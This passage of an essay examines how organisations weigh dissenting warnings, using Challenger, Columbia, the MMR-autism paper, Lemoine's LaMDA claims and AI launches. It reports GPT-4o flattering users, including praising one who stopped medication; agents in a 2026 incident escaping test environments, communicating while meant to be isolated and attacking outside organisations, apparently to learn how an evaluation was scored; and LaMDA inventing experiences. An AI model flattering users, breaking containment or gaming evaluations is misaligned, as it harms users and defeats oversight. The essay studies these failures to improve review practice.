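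Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and says that only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weak support, because several of them were managers who would presumably rather have made a mistake than committed misconduct. Boisjoly's complaint also points to a gap in her interpretation, because NASA's culture may explain why everyone else accepted the risk but doesn't explain why he and Thompson refused to.

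Thiokol's managers knew that they were overriding their engineers, because they had just listened to them. There is much less evidence that they, or the managers at Marshall, believed the launch was unsafe. They had an argument that the second O-ring would seal if the first one didn't, and they seem to have believed it. Vaughan's account fits the years of accepted O-ring damage well, while the commission's better describes the half hour in which four managers stopped asking their engineers.

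If Vaughan is right, the burden of proof had been shifting to objectors for years before the teleconference. Every shuttle that returned safely with damaged O-rings made objecting harder, because the objector had to explain why the next flight would be different. More honest managers wouldn't have solved this problem.

Thiokol was still working on a solution to O-ring erosion in December 1985 when it asked NASA to close its file on the problem. Asked why, the engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems open for six months or more. On 23 January, five days before the launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the O-rings didn't come up as an open problem in the final reviews.

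NASA had a similar failure in January 2003, when foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. According to NASA (2013), Bob Page, who chaired the group studying photographs of the launch, asked a shuttle manager named Wayne Hale to explore getting military images of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three requests for images, and Spaceflight Now reports that investigators counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers turned the request down because they had concluded, without adequate data in Vaughan's view, that the wing would only need repairs after landing. The engineers had asked only for evidence, and the refusal left that conclusion untested. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and the official accident report, CAIB (2003), says managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Columbia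 broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew members, and NASA created its independent technical authority afterwards.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

Thiokol's engineers had photographs and test results, but some of the OpenAI testers who had doubts about an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had only an impression. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One user reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

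OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before launch. The company ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model.

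The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

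### Why the metrics missed it

None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, so good scores said nothing about it either way.

The A/B test was worse, because sycophancy could improve its results. It measured thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, among other things, and people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also added those same ratings to the rewards it used to train the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it is good for its users.

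Some invented numbers show how to read such a result. Suppose that after hearing from the testers, OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance that the update had a serious problem of this kind. Suppose also that a model with the problem has a 90% chance of doing well in an A/B test, and a model without it has a 60% chance. After a good result, the odds that the problem exists are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 0.375$$

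which is a probability of about 27%. The good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. Instead, the company treated it as a reason to set the testers' doubts aside.

It's hard to say whether the people who approved the launch were being unreasonable, because OpenAI hasn't said how often testers feel that an update is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it. If they say so about every update, their doubts mean very little. But the company could have found out more with modest effort. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and public tests for it already existed. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, then checked whether the model was flattering people. A week's delay would not have defeated any urgent purpose.

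### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates before launch
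- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The next month, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 included results from sycophancy tests, so the company seems to have kept at least part of its second promise.

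The first promise is the most important because it changes who has the burden of proof. Under it, testers with a serious doubt no longer need a supporting metric to stop a launch. There seems to be no public record of how often OpenAI has blocked a launch for this reason. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns, which is consistent with the promise, but we don't know whether they had measurements or only impressions.

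### The warnings before the 2026 break-in

A release date can also affect how a company guards a model while testing it. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries the report, says the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. Months after the emails, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

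According to a summary in The Straits Times, which published the same article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. OpenAI has also called the break-in a "warning shot".

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in August. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation yet. The emails could matter to the case, because a company can't easily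 call a danger unforeseeable if its employees had warned about it in writing.

The reported answer to the two employees was poor regardless of what happened later. They had said the monitoring was inadequate, and a release date has no bearing on whether that was true. Mulloy at least disputed the engineering. Executives may sometimes have good reasons to accept a risk to keep to a schedule, but somebody should first find out how large the risk is, and the executives should then say that they are accepting it.

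Whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack is not established. For it to have done so:

1. the new monitoring would have had to cover the evaluation in which the attack began, which took place months after the emails
2. it would have had to detect the agents' behaviour before they did any damage
3. someone would have had to understand the alert and stop the test in time

If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about a third. The true figures could be much higher or lower. OpenAI has expanded monitoring since the attack, which suggests it now sees monitoring as a large part of the solution. But it did so after learning what the agents could do, and the two employees may have been asking for something more limited.

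The emails look decisive in hindsight, and it's unclear how many other warnings the same executives had received. But even without foreseeing the attack, they could have asked someone how closely the company was watching its tests.

An AI developer should decide well before a deadline what it must show before going ahead with a launch or a risky test. If a concern leaves one of those requirements in doubt, the developer should hold the launch or test unless a named executive accepts the risk in writing. Before dismissing a concern because a metric looks good, it should ask whether the metric would have looked worse if the concern were correct.

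## How mistaken warnings gain force

Requiring a company to show that its models are safe before launch makes it less likely to dismiss a correct concern, but also allows a mistaken one to stop a launch. The delay does little harm if somebody examines the concern promptly and finds the mistake. It can do far more harm if the warning spreads first, because people who have acted on a claim, or argued for it in public, are slow to give it up.

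The claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism spread around the world before outsiders could check it. A Google engineer's 2022 claim that a chatbot was sentient became famous in the same way, though it did much less harm.

### Twelve children and a press conference

On 26 February 1998, the medical school of the Royal Free Hospital in London held a press conference about a paper that *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published two days later. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described 12 children with developmental problems, nearly all of whom also had inflamed bowels. The parents of eight linked the first behavioural symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. These symptoms had supposedly begun an average of 6.3 days after the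 injection.

The 1998 Lancet paper on the MMR vaccine and autism conceded that it hadn't proved a link. At the press conference, however, its lead author, Andrew Wakefield, urged the use of separate vaccines instead of MMR. Nobody had yet repeated the work. The same was true of cold fusion when two chemists announced it to the press in 1989.

Even if every detail had been accurate, 12 such children could have revealed very little about the vaccine. Toddlers receive it at around the age when parents first notice signs of autism. As an invented example, say that 600,000 children have the injection in a year, and that one in 1,000 of them shows the first signs of autism at a random time in the following 12 months. The number whose signs would appear within two weeks purely by chance is

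$$600{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 23$$

A doctor who went looking for such families could fill a 12-patient study with coincidences. To find out whether the vaccine matters, someone has to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

### What the medical records showed

The journalist Brian Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records. In *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed*, Deer (2011) found that most of the families had reached Wakefield through anti-MMR campaigners or had links to them. Patients recruited this way were bound to include many whose parents blamed the vaccine.

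The hospital had recorded 11 of the 12 families as blaming the vaccine, but the paper left out three of those 11 reports. This made the evidence look stronger by shortening the longest gap between injection and symptoms from four months to 14 days. In a version that circulated at the hospital six months before publication, nine families blamed the vaccine and the longest gap was 56 days.

The paper also got other details wrong. It listed nine children with regressive autism, in which a child loses skills after developing normally, but only one clearly had it. A boy known as child 11 had his first symptoms a month before his vaccination, according to his records.

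Wakefield also had undisclosed financial interests. Two years before the paper appeared, a solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers had hired him at £150 an hour, and he eventually received £435,643 plus expenses. He and the solicitor had described the "new syndrome" in a funding application before the project investigated any of the children. In 1997 he filed for a patent on a single measles vaccine, which could have competed with MMR.

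The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield dishonest and struck him off the medical register in 2010. He denies wrongdoing. Few employees who raise concerns about AI models are likely to have a secret contract with a litigator, but honest people can easily make the same mistake in choosing their cases. If the engineer with four suspicious logs asks the whole company for more examples of the model cheating, forty may arrive by evening. They would show that the model sometimes cheats, but not how often, because nobody sends in logs in which it didn't cheat.

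### The Danish studies

Denmark records vaccinations and psychiatric diagnoses in national registers, so researchers there could make the comparison the *Lancet* paper lacked. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) followed every child born in the country from 1991 to 1998. A second Danish study, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), covered children born from 1999 to 2010.

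| Study and diagnosis | Children in the study | Children diagnosed | Risk with MMR relative to risk without (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, autistic disorder | 537,303 | 316 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| 2002, other autistic-spectrum disorders | 537,303 | 422 | 0.83 (0.65 to 1.07) |
| 2019, autism | 657,461 | 6,517 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |

A ratio below 1 means vaccinated children had a slightly lower risk, but all three intervals include 1, so the difference may be due to chance. The 2002 results were compatible with a 24% increase in autistic disorder, while the 2019 results rule out an increase much above 2%. The later study also found no increase among children with autistic siblings, who might have been especially susceptible.

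In 2002, Madsen and colleagues found no difference in autism diagnoses between vaccinated and unvaccinated children of the same age, but their raw numbers could easily have started another scare. Vaccinated children had about 16 diagnoses of autistic disorder per 100,000 years of follow-up, roughly 45% more than the 11 among unvaccinated children. The raw rates differed because the study counted each child as unvaccinated until the day of the injection. Much of the unvaccinated time therefore belonged to one-year-olds, while the average age at diagnosis was over four.

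The first Danish study came out more than four years after the warning, and by then many British parents had declined the MMR vaccine for their children. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, which followed a large group of British children, found that MMR uptake fell from 93% in 1993–1998 to 87% in 1999–2004. The share of children without the vaccine nearly doubled, from 7% to 13%. Measles is so contagious that a change of this size matters, and outbreaks followed.

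A child can catch measles while waiting for a separate injection, though many parents probably saw little downside in asking for one. Handwashing in Vienna did have little downside, and it worked even though the theory behind it was doubtful. A company should consider what harm or burden a precaution could bring before adopting it on weak evidence, as the US government learned from its 1976 vaccination programme against swine flu.

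### Where someone could have stopped it

Several people and institutions had a chance to catch the errors.

| When | Who could have checked | Why the claim survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Co-authors and hospital colleagues | An earlier version had different numbers, but apparently nobody compared it with the medical records |
| Before publication | The journal's editors and reviewers | They could see that the study had no comparison group, but they published it anyway, and they didn't know about the patent or the lawyers' money |
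| February 1998 | The medical school | It promoted the claim before anyone had replicated it, and within days its managers met Wakefield to discuss a joint company |
| From 1998 | Journalists | Many gave both sides similar room, although the evidence was very unequal |
| 2004 | The medical school again | An investigation failed to find false statements that the regulator later exposed |

According to MDedge, *The Lancet* cited the undisclosed patent and funding when it retracted the paper. Not knowing about them only partly excuses the journal for publishing it, because a reviewer could still have seen that 12 patients with no comparison group were poor evidence.

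Giving both sides equal time works well when people disagree about values, such as whether parents should be free to refuse vaccines, but it works badly for factual questions. If a broadcaster has one guest present a study of 12 children and another present a study of half a million, viewers will probably think that experts are evenly split. A company can make the same mistake when it invites one person from each side to a meeting and concludes that the evidence is evenly balanced.

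Ten of the paper's 13 authors disowned it in 2004, as Science News' *Journal retracts flawed study linking MMR vaccine and autism* reported, but it was not fully retracted until six years later. The Lancet (2010) retracted it mainly because it falsely stated that the children were "consecutively referred" and that an ethics committee had approved the study. By then the second claim had little to do with whether the vaccine was safe, but a regulator with the power to demand records could prove both claims false.

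### Availability cascades

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When this habit combines with social pressure, it can produce what *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls an "availability cascade," in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it.

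Kuran and Sunstein describe two kinds of cascade that can spread a belief. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief in public, whatever they privately think, because they want approval or fear criticism. A cascade can stay within a small group, such as one company's employees.

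Joining an informational cascade can be perfectly rational. Imagine that employees take turns to say whether a model is dangerous. They start out thinking it is as likely as not, and each has a private impression that is right two times out of three. The first two say that it is dangerous. The third has the opposite impression but is outnumbered two to one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her reasons in the same way and learns nothing from her answer. After 50 people have agreed, the odds that the model is dangerous are still only

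$$2 \times 2 = 4 \text{ to } 1$$

so there is a one-in-five chance that all 50 are wrong. Fifty people who had written down their impressions separately would have been far more informative.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried chemical waste. In the late 1970s wet weather brought some of it to the surface, and frightened residents campaigned to leave. The government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein consider the episode a costly error, in which officials responded to public alarm that went beyond the evidence of harm.

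The psychologist Paul Slovic is more sympathetic to the public in disputes like this. The LitCharts study guide to Daniel Kahneman's account of the debate contrasts Slovic's position with Sunstein's view that regulators can calculate risk in lives and dollars. On Slovic's account, people may reasonably object more to chemicals that a company put under their homes than to an equal risk they chose. Sunstein (2001) replies in *The Laws of Fear* that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy follows the statistics.

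Slovic's objection seems right about what the government owed the residents, since that depends partly on fairness. It doesn't help much with the factual question of whether the chemicals were making people ill. That question was hard to answer at Love Canal because few people lived there and some diseases take years to appear.

Correct beliefs can also spread in cascades. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the struggle for black civil rights, and they accept that campaigns often draw attention to neglected problems. If people are just repeating a concern, an executive has reason to ignore how many of them raise it, but not to think the concern is wrong.

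### Lemoine's evidence

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing an internal chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that LaMDA began producing answers about its rights and personhood when Lemoine asked it about religion. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings or experiences of its own.

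In April 2022 Lemoine shared his evidence with Google's top executives. It was an interview in which LaMDA described itself as a person who felt joy and loneliness and feared being turned off. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, explained how he and a collaborator had made it:

- They combined nine conversations from two days in March.
- They cut the text for length and sometimes changed the order.
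- They edited some of their own questions and marked where they had done so.
- They left LaMDA's wording alone, although they sometimes joined several replies together.

They also linked to the full conversations and told colleagues where to find the logs, so the editing was fairly open and anyone at Google with access could check it.

Lemoine's questions were a bigger problem. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. Developers train chatbots like LaMDA on human writing to continue a conversation plausibly, so it would probably have agreed whether or not it was sentient. Its answer was therefore very little evidence of sentience.

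Some of LaMDA's other answers were plainly false, such as that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Lemoine himself disputed its claim that its code contained variables for its emotions, replying that a neural network with billions of weights wasn't that easy to read. When he asked why it made up stories about things it hadn't done, its answer was that it was trying to empathise. Since it made up some of its experiences, its accounts of the others weren't reliable evidence.

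The journalist Nitasha Tiku then tried LaMDA herself. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it didn't. Lemoine said she had treated it like a robot, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. This may well be true, but it applies equally to his own conversations. No answer could count against the claim that LaMDA was sentient if a yes was taken as evidence and a no was dismissed as politeness.

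Lemoine told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA as a priest, not as a scientist, and had tried to design experiments afterwards. In a tweet quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why 'Is LaMDA Sentient?' Is an Empty Question*, he wrote that his opinions about LaMDA's sentience were based on his religious beliefs.

### Google's answer

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, examined Lemoine's claim and dismissed it. Agüera y Arcas was open to the idea of machine consciousness, and argued in *The Economist* that same week that neural networks were moving towards it. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion from Lemoine's, according to the Deccan Herald.

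Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that outside experts also rejected the claim almost unanimously. They could judge the transcript well because they understood how a language model could produce it. Their agreement is weaker evidence about sentience in general, which isn't an engineering question.

Lemoine had a fair point when he argued that science couldn't settle the matter because there was no accepted definition of sentience (Theos, 2022). During the interview, his collaborator had also admitted to LaMDA that no conclusive test existed. Google's spokesperson said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it", but the published statement didn't describe that evidence. Google had good reason to reject Lemoine's argument but less reason to state flatly that such models weren't sentient,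 although few people would have thought it very likely that they were.

Lemoine, a trained tester, had come to believe that a chatbot was a person, so many ordinary users probably would too. Google researchers had warned in January 2022 that people might confide in chatbots that imitate humans. A reviewer could have rejected Lemoine's claim of sentience and opened a separate file on the risk of users treating chatbots as people. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said when asked that he worried about such beliefs spreading and predicted "more like this".

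Companies disagree about how to handle the question of AI consciousness. Anthropic has said it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it began a research programme on their welfare in 2025. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has warned about the growing number of people who think chatbots are conscious (Fortune, 2022, in a later update to its article on Lemoine). A company with either view could still review an employee's claim that a model is sentient by asking what the model would have said if it weren't.

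### Whether punishment spreads the claim

Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", and nobody replied. Five days later the *Washington Post* published Tiku's article, and Lemoine posted the interview online, where it went viral. Google dismissed him in July.

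The order of events doesn't fit very well with the story that Google made Lemoine famous by silencing him, because he had begun taking his case outside the company before his suspension. He had already invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee. The day before the suspension, he gave documents to a senator's office. He had also invited Tiku over in early June, apparently while he could still log in. (Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* puts the leave after his statements to the press, but Tiku's article already mentions the leave.)

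Google said it had spent many months explaining to Lemoine why it thought he was wrong. Lemoine said the human resources department had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently. If this is accurate, part of the company was responding to him instead of to his claim. But he might have gone public even after a perfect review, because he also thought Google shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

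Lemoine's suspension probably helped the story spread, because a conflict between an employee and a powerful company is easier for reporters to write about than a transcript. Two days after Tiku's article, a headline in SFist (2022) already described him as having "predictably" become a "techie hero and martyr". Google had also dismissed two prominent AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after they criticised its language models. That history may have made it easier for outsiders to believe the company was hiding something. Mitchell herself, however, read Lemoine's document and saw only a computer program.

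The claim seems to have persuaded few people inside Google. Kuran and Sunstein's theory would predict this, because people with good information of their own are less likely to adopt a belief just because others hold it, and many Google employees could talk to LaMDA themselves. Outsiders had only the transcript and each other's reactions to it.

Wakefield's case suggests the opposite. His employer promoted his claim from the start, and it spread for years before anyone punished him. He kept promoting it after he was struck off the medical register, and in 2016 he directed a film alleging that the US government had covered up a link between MMR and autism.

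Two cases can't show whether punishing mistaken dissenters generally makes their claims spread. A survey that found more retaliation among people who had gone public couldn't show this either, because companies also punish employees for going public. To tell whether the punishment led people to go public or resulted from it, researchers would need to know when each happened and follow people who stayed silent after their companies rejected their concerns. Punishment probably gives some dissenters less to lose and reporters a better story, but there is little evidence for this.

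An AI developer should have someone independent repeat the key observation before the company or the employee publicises a striking claim. It should then tell staff what the check found and why. It should handle any breach of confidentiality separately, so that nobody mistakes a disciplinary decision for a finding about the model.

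## Whether sound and unsound dissenters can be told apart by their traits

Checking a striking claim takes time, so a busy reviewer may try to judge the person who made it instead. But personal traits don't reliably identify mistaken dissenters, even if the cases of Wakefield, who was secretly working for a litigator, and Lemoine, who based his conclusion on his religious beliefs, suggest that they do.

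### Langmuir's six signs

The best-known list of such giveaways comes from Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who gave a talk in 1953 about honest scientists who fool themselves. Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, describes six signs of "the science of things that aren't so":

1. A barely detectable cause produces the full effect, and a stronger cause doesn't produce a larger one.
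2. The effect is close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or takes a great many measurements to show.
3. Supporters claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
6. The ratio of supporters to critics rises to about 50%, then falls away to nothing.

We can test the list on surprising claims whose outcome we now know. The claim that bacteria cause ulcers proved correct, and so did the claim that a protein can be infectious. In 1982 the neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed that an infectious protein caused scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. He named it a prion. Every infectious agent then known carried genes made of DNA or RNA, but a prion had none. Researchers now think that misshapen prion proteins force normal ones into the same shape. Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997, although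 some scientists still suspected an undiscovered virus.

The other two claims proved wrong. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made faint lights look brighter. Several colleagues confirmed it, but Blondlot's readings later stayed the same when a visitor secretly removed part of the apparatus. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a biologist at Berkeley, began arguing in print that HIV was harmless and didn't cause AIDS. He later sat on an advisory panel to South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, whose government was slow to provide HIV drugs. *Farewell to Peter Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* recounts that many people blame that delay for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths and infections.

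| Sign | Ulcer bacterium (correct) | Prions (correct) | N-rays (incorrect) | Harmless HIV (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger cause, no larger effect | No | Partly: a tiny dose can still kill | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| 2. Barely detectable | No: visible under a microscope | At first: nobody had purified the agent | Yes: a faint glow in a dark room | Doesn't apply |
| 3. Great accuracy | No | No | Yes | No |
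| 4. Fantastic theory | It seemed so in 1983 | Yes | Yes | No: many viruses are harmless |
| 5. Excuses | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Support rises, then vanishes | No | No | Yes | No |

N-rays fit every sign on Langmuir's list, but he used them to draw it up, so they are not a fair test of it. The list does badly on the other cases. Duesberg's claim fits only one sign, while Prusiner's claim about prions fits one clearly and perhaps three more. A reviewer using the list in the 1980s would have been more suspicious of Prusiner than of Duesberg.

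The first three signs concern the measurement of weak effects, so they hardly apply to someone who denies an effect. Duesberg could even have used them against his opponents, since he argued that HIV infected too few of a patient's cells to do the damage. The fourth sign points the wrong way in these cases. The sixth is no help to a reviewer, who can't wait to see whether support vanishes. (Support for Duesberg's view never came near half of scientists, and it hasn't vanished either. The Skeptic's *Peter Duesberg is dead, but his legacy of AIDS denial lives on* reports that it has outlived him.)

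Making excuses for contrary evidence is the trait that comes closest to separating unsound dissenters from sound ones. Duesberg blamed AIDS on drug use and, in people with haemophilia, on the blood-clotting products they received. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported that among British men with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate had stayed at 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but had reached 81 per 1,000 in those with it. Duesberg then blamed the HIV drug AZT.

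But a correct answer can sound like an excuse, as Semmelweis's explanation of the low death rate in early 1847 probably did. Unlike an excuse, his explanation could have been confirmed from the hospital's records.

Four hand-picked cases prove very little in any event. Suppose each sign were no better than a coin toss. The chance that a particular sign would be present in both incorrect cases and absent from both correct ones is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of six signs would do so is

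$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^6 \approx 0.32$$

Eminence separates the same four cases perfectly, but the two eminent dissenters were wrong and the two junior ones were right. Blondlot belonged to the French Academy of Sciences and Duesberg was a respected cancer researcher, whereas Marshall was a trainee and Prusiner was in danger of not getting tenure. *Professor Duesberg Leaves the Lab*, a sympathetic obituary in Chronicles, notes that Duesberg also had distinguished allies, including the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis. These cases don't justify companies distrusting their most senior researchers.

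Publicity is no better as a guide, because a reviewer who disliked salesmanship would have rejected Prusiner as well as Wakefield. Wakefield announced his claim at a press conference, and Prusiner's story reached the front page of the *San Francisco Chronicle* before his paper appeared, according to *A conversation with Stanley Prusiner* (Neill, 2024). Prusiner also named the prion before anyone had established that it existed, and a co-author refused to continue with the paper because of this, according to *An Orthodox Heresy* (Reeves, 2002). Reeves thinks Prusiner's success may owe at least as much to his rhetoric as to his evidence.

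### Bauer's criticism

Henry Bauer, a chemist turned historian and philosopher of science, wants scientists to stop using the phrase "pathological science". In *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct* (2002), he argues that plenty of admired research shows one or another of the signs of pathological science. Particle physicists look for effects at the limits of detection, atomic clocks are accurate to ten decimal places or more, and cosmologists propose universes with eleven dimensions. He also cites the writer Richard Rhodes's observation that the signs fit the discovery of prions.

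These examples show that no single sign is enough to reject a claim. The signs could still be more common among incorrect claims than correct ones, but nobody seems to have counted. Langmuir drew up his list from failures alone, much as the managers before the Challenger launch looked only at flights with damage.

Some of the signs could also be made more precise. A claim of great accuracy can be sound, as with an atomic clock, whose accuracy other people can check. Blondlot, however, claimed to locate a beam to within a tenth of a millimetre after it had come through slits two millimetres wide. Claiming more accuracy than the apparatus can deliver is a much better warning sign than claiming great accuracy in general, but a reviewer has to study the apparatus to notice it, and is then no longer judging the person.

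Bauer's better argument is that the same scientists have been both right and wrong, and he finds no sign that they worked differently when they were wrong. Blondlot had earned praise for measuring the speed of X-rays by judging brightness by eye, the same method that later misled him. Charles Barkla won a Nobel Prize for work on X-rays and then was mistaken about another supposed X-ray effect. If Bauer is right, even someone who studied these scientists' habits closely couldn't have told their good results from their bad ones.

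### What a non-expert can go by

Suppose a compliance officer who isn't a machine learning researcher has to judge a dispute between the engineer with four suspicious logs and the head of the evaluation team, who says the engineer has misread them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a non-expert choose between two experts.

| Evidence | Can the officer get it? | Main weakness |
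|---|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Yes, in writing | The technical steps are hard to check, and fluent people seem better informed |
| How many other experts agree | Yes | They may all be relying on the same evaluation |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Yes | The appraisers may share the mistake |
| Interests and biases | Partly | Both sides, and the officer, work for the company |
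| Track records | Rarely | Few people have raised enough concerns that somebody later settled |

An officer who can't follow the technical arguments can still notice whether each side answers the other's points. If the team head rebuts each of the engineer's points and the engineer never replies, Goldman would count that as some evidence of the team head's greater expertise, though not as proof. The officer can also check the parts of the argument that need no expertise, starting with whether the team head has opened the four logs.

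Numbers can mislead here just as they do in an informational cascade. Once one expert, $X$, has endorsed a claim $H$, the agreement of a second, $Y$, multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees}, H)}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees}, \text{not } H)}$$

If $Y$ would follow $X$ whether or not $H$ was true, this ratio equals 1 and $Y$'s opinion adds nothing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument.

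Conflicts of interest can greatly affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing about such conflicts helps a non-expert choose between experts only if one side is more compromised than the other. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may be biased. This fairly describes a company about to launch a product, where the team head may want the launch to go ahead and the engineer may want to be right.

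Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A non-expert can't predict an eclipse but can see whether one happens, and so learn which astronomers to trust. Similarly, the officer could look up which researchers' past concerns had held up under testing. But each researcher will have few past concerns to check, and someone guessing on four yes-or-no questions has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. Concerns also vary in difficulty, so an employee who reports only obvious faults will have a better record than one who looks for subtle ones.

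A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether non-experts can reliably settle such disputes. That may be too pessimistic about easy cases, such as one where a team head never opened the logs. But in harder cases, the officer would do better to have someone examine the claim than to choose which side to believe.

### Galileo and the crank

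Dissenters sometimes point out that people also mocked or persecuted Galileo, and he was right. The obituary in Chronicles makes a similar case for Duesberg, on the grounds that officials smeared him instead of debating him. Even if they did, this has no bearing on whether HIV causes AIDS.

The argument confuses the chance that people ridicule a correct idea with the chance that a ridiculed idea is correct. Prusiner himself said after winning the Nobel Prize that "Ninety-nine percent of new ideas are wrong", as Weiss, in *Nobel Prize Vindicates Ridiculed Researcher*, reported. That was a remark and not a measurement, but it will do for an example. Out of 1,000 radical ideas, 10 are then correct and 990 aren't. If scientists ridicule 90% of each group, they ridicule 9 correct ideas and 891 incorrect ones, so the share of ridiculed ideas that are correct is

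$$\frac{9}{9 + 891} = 1\%$$

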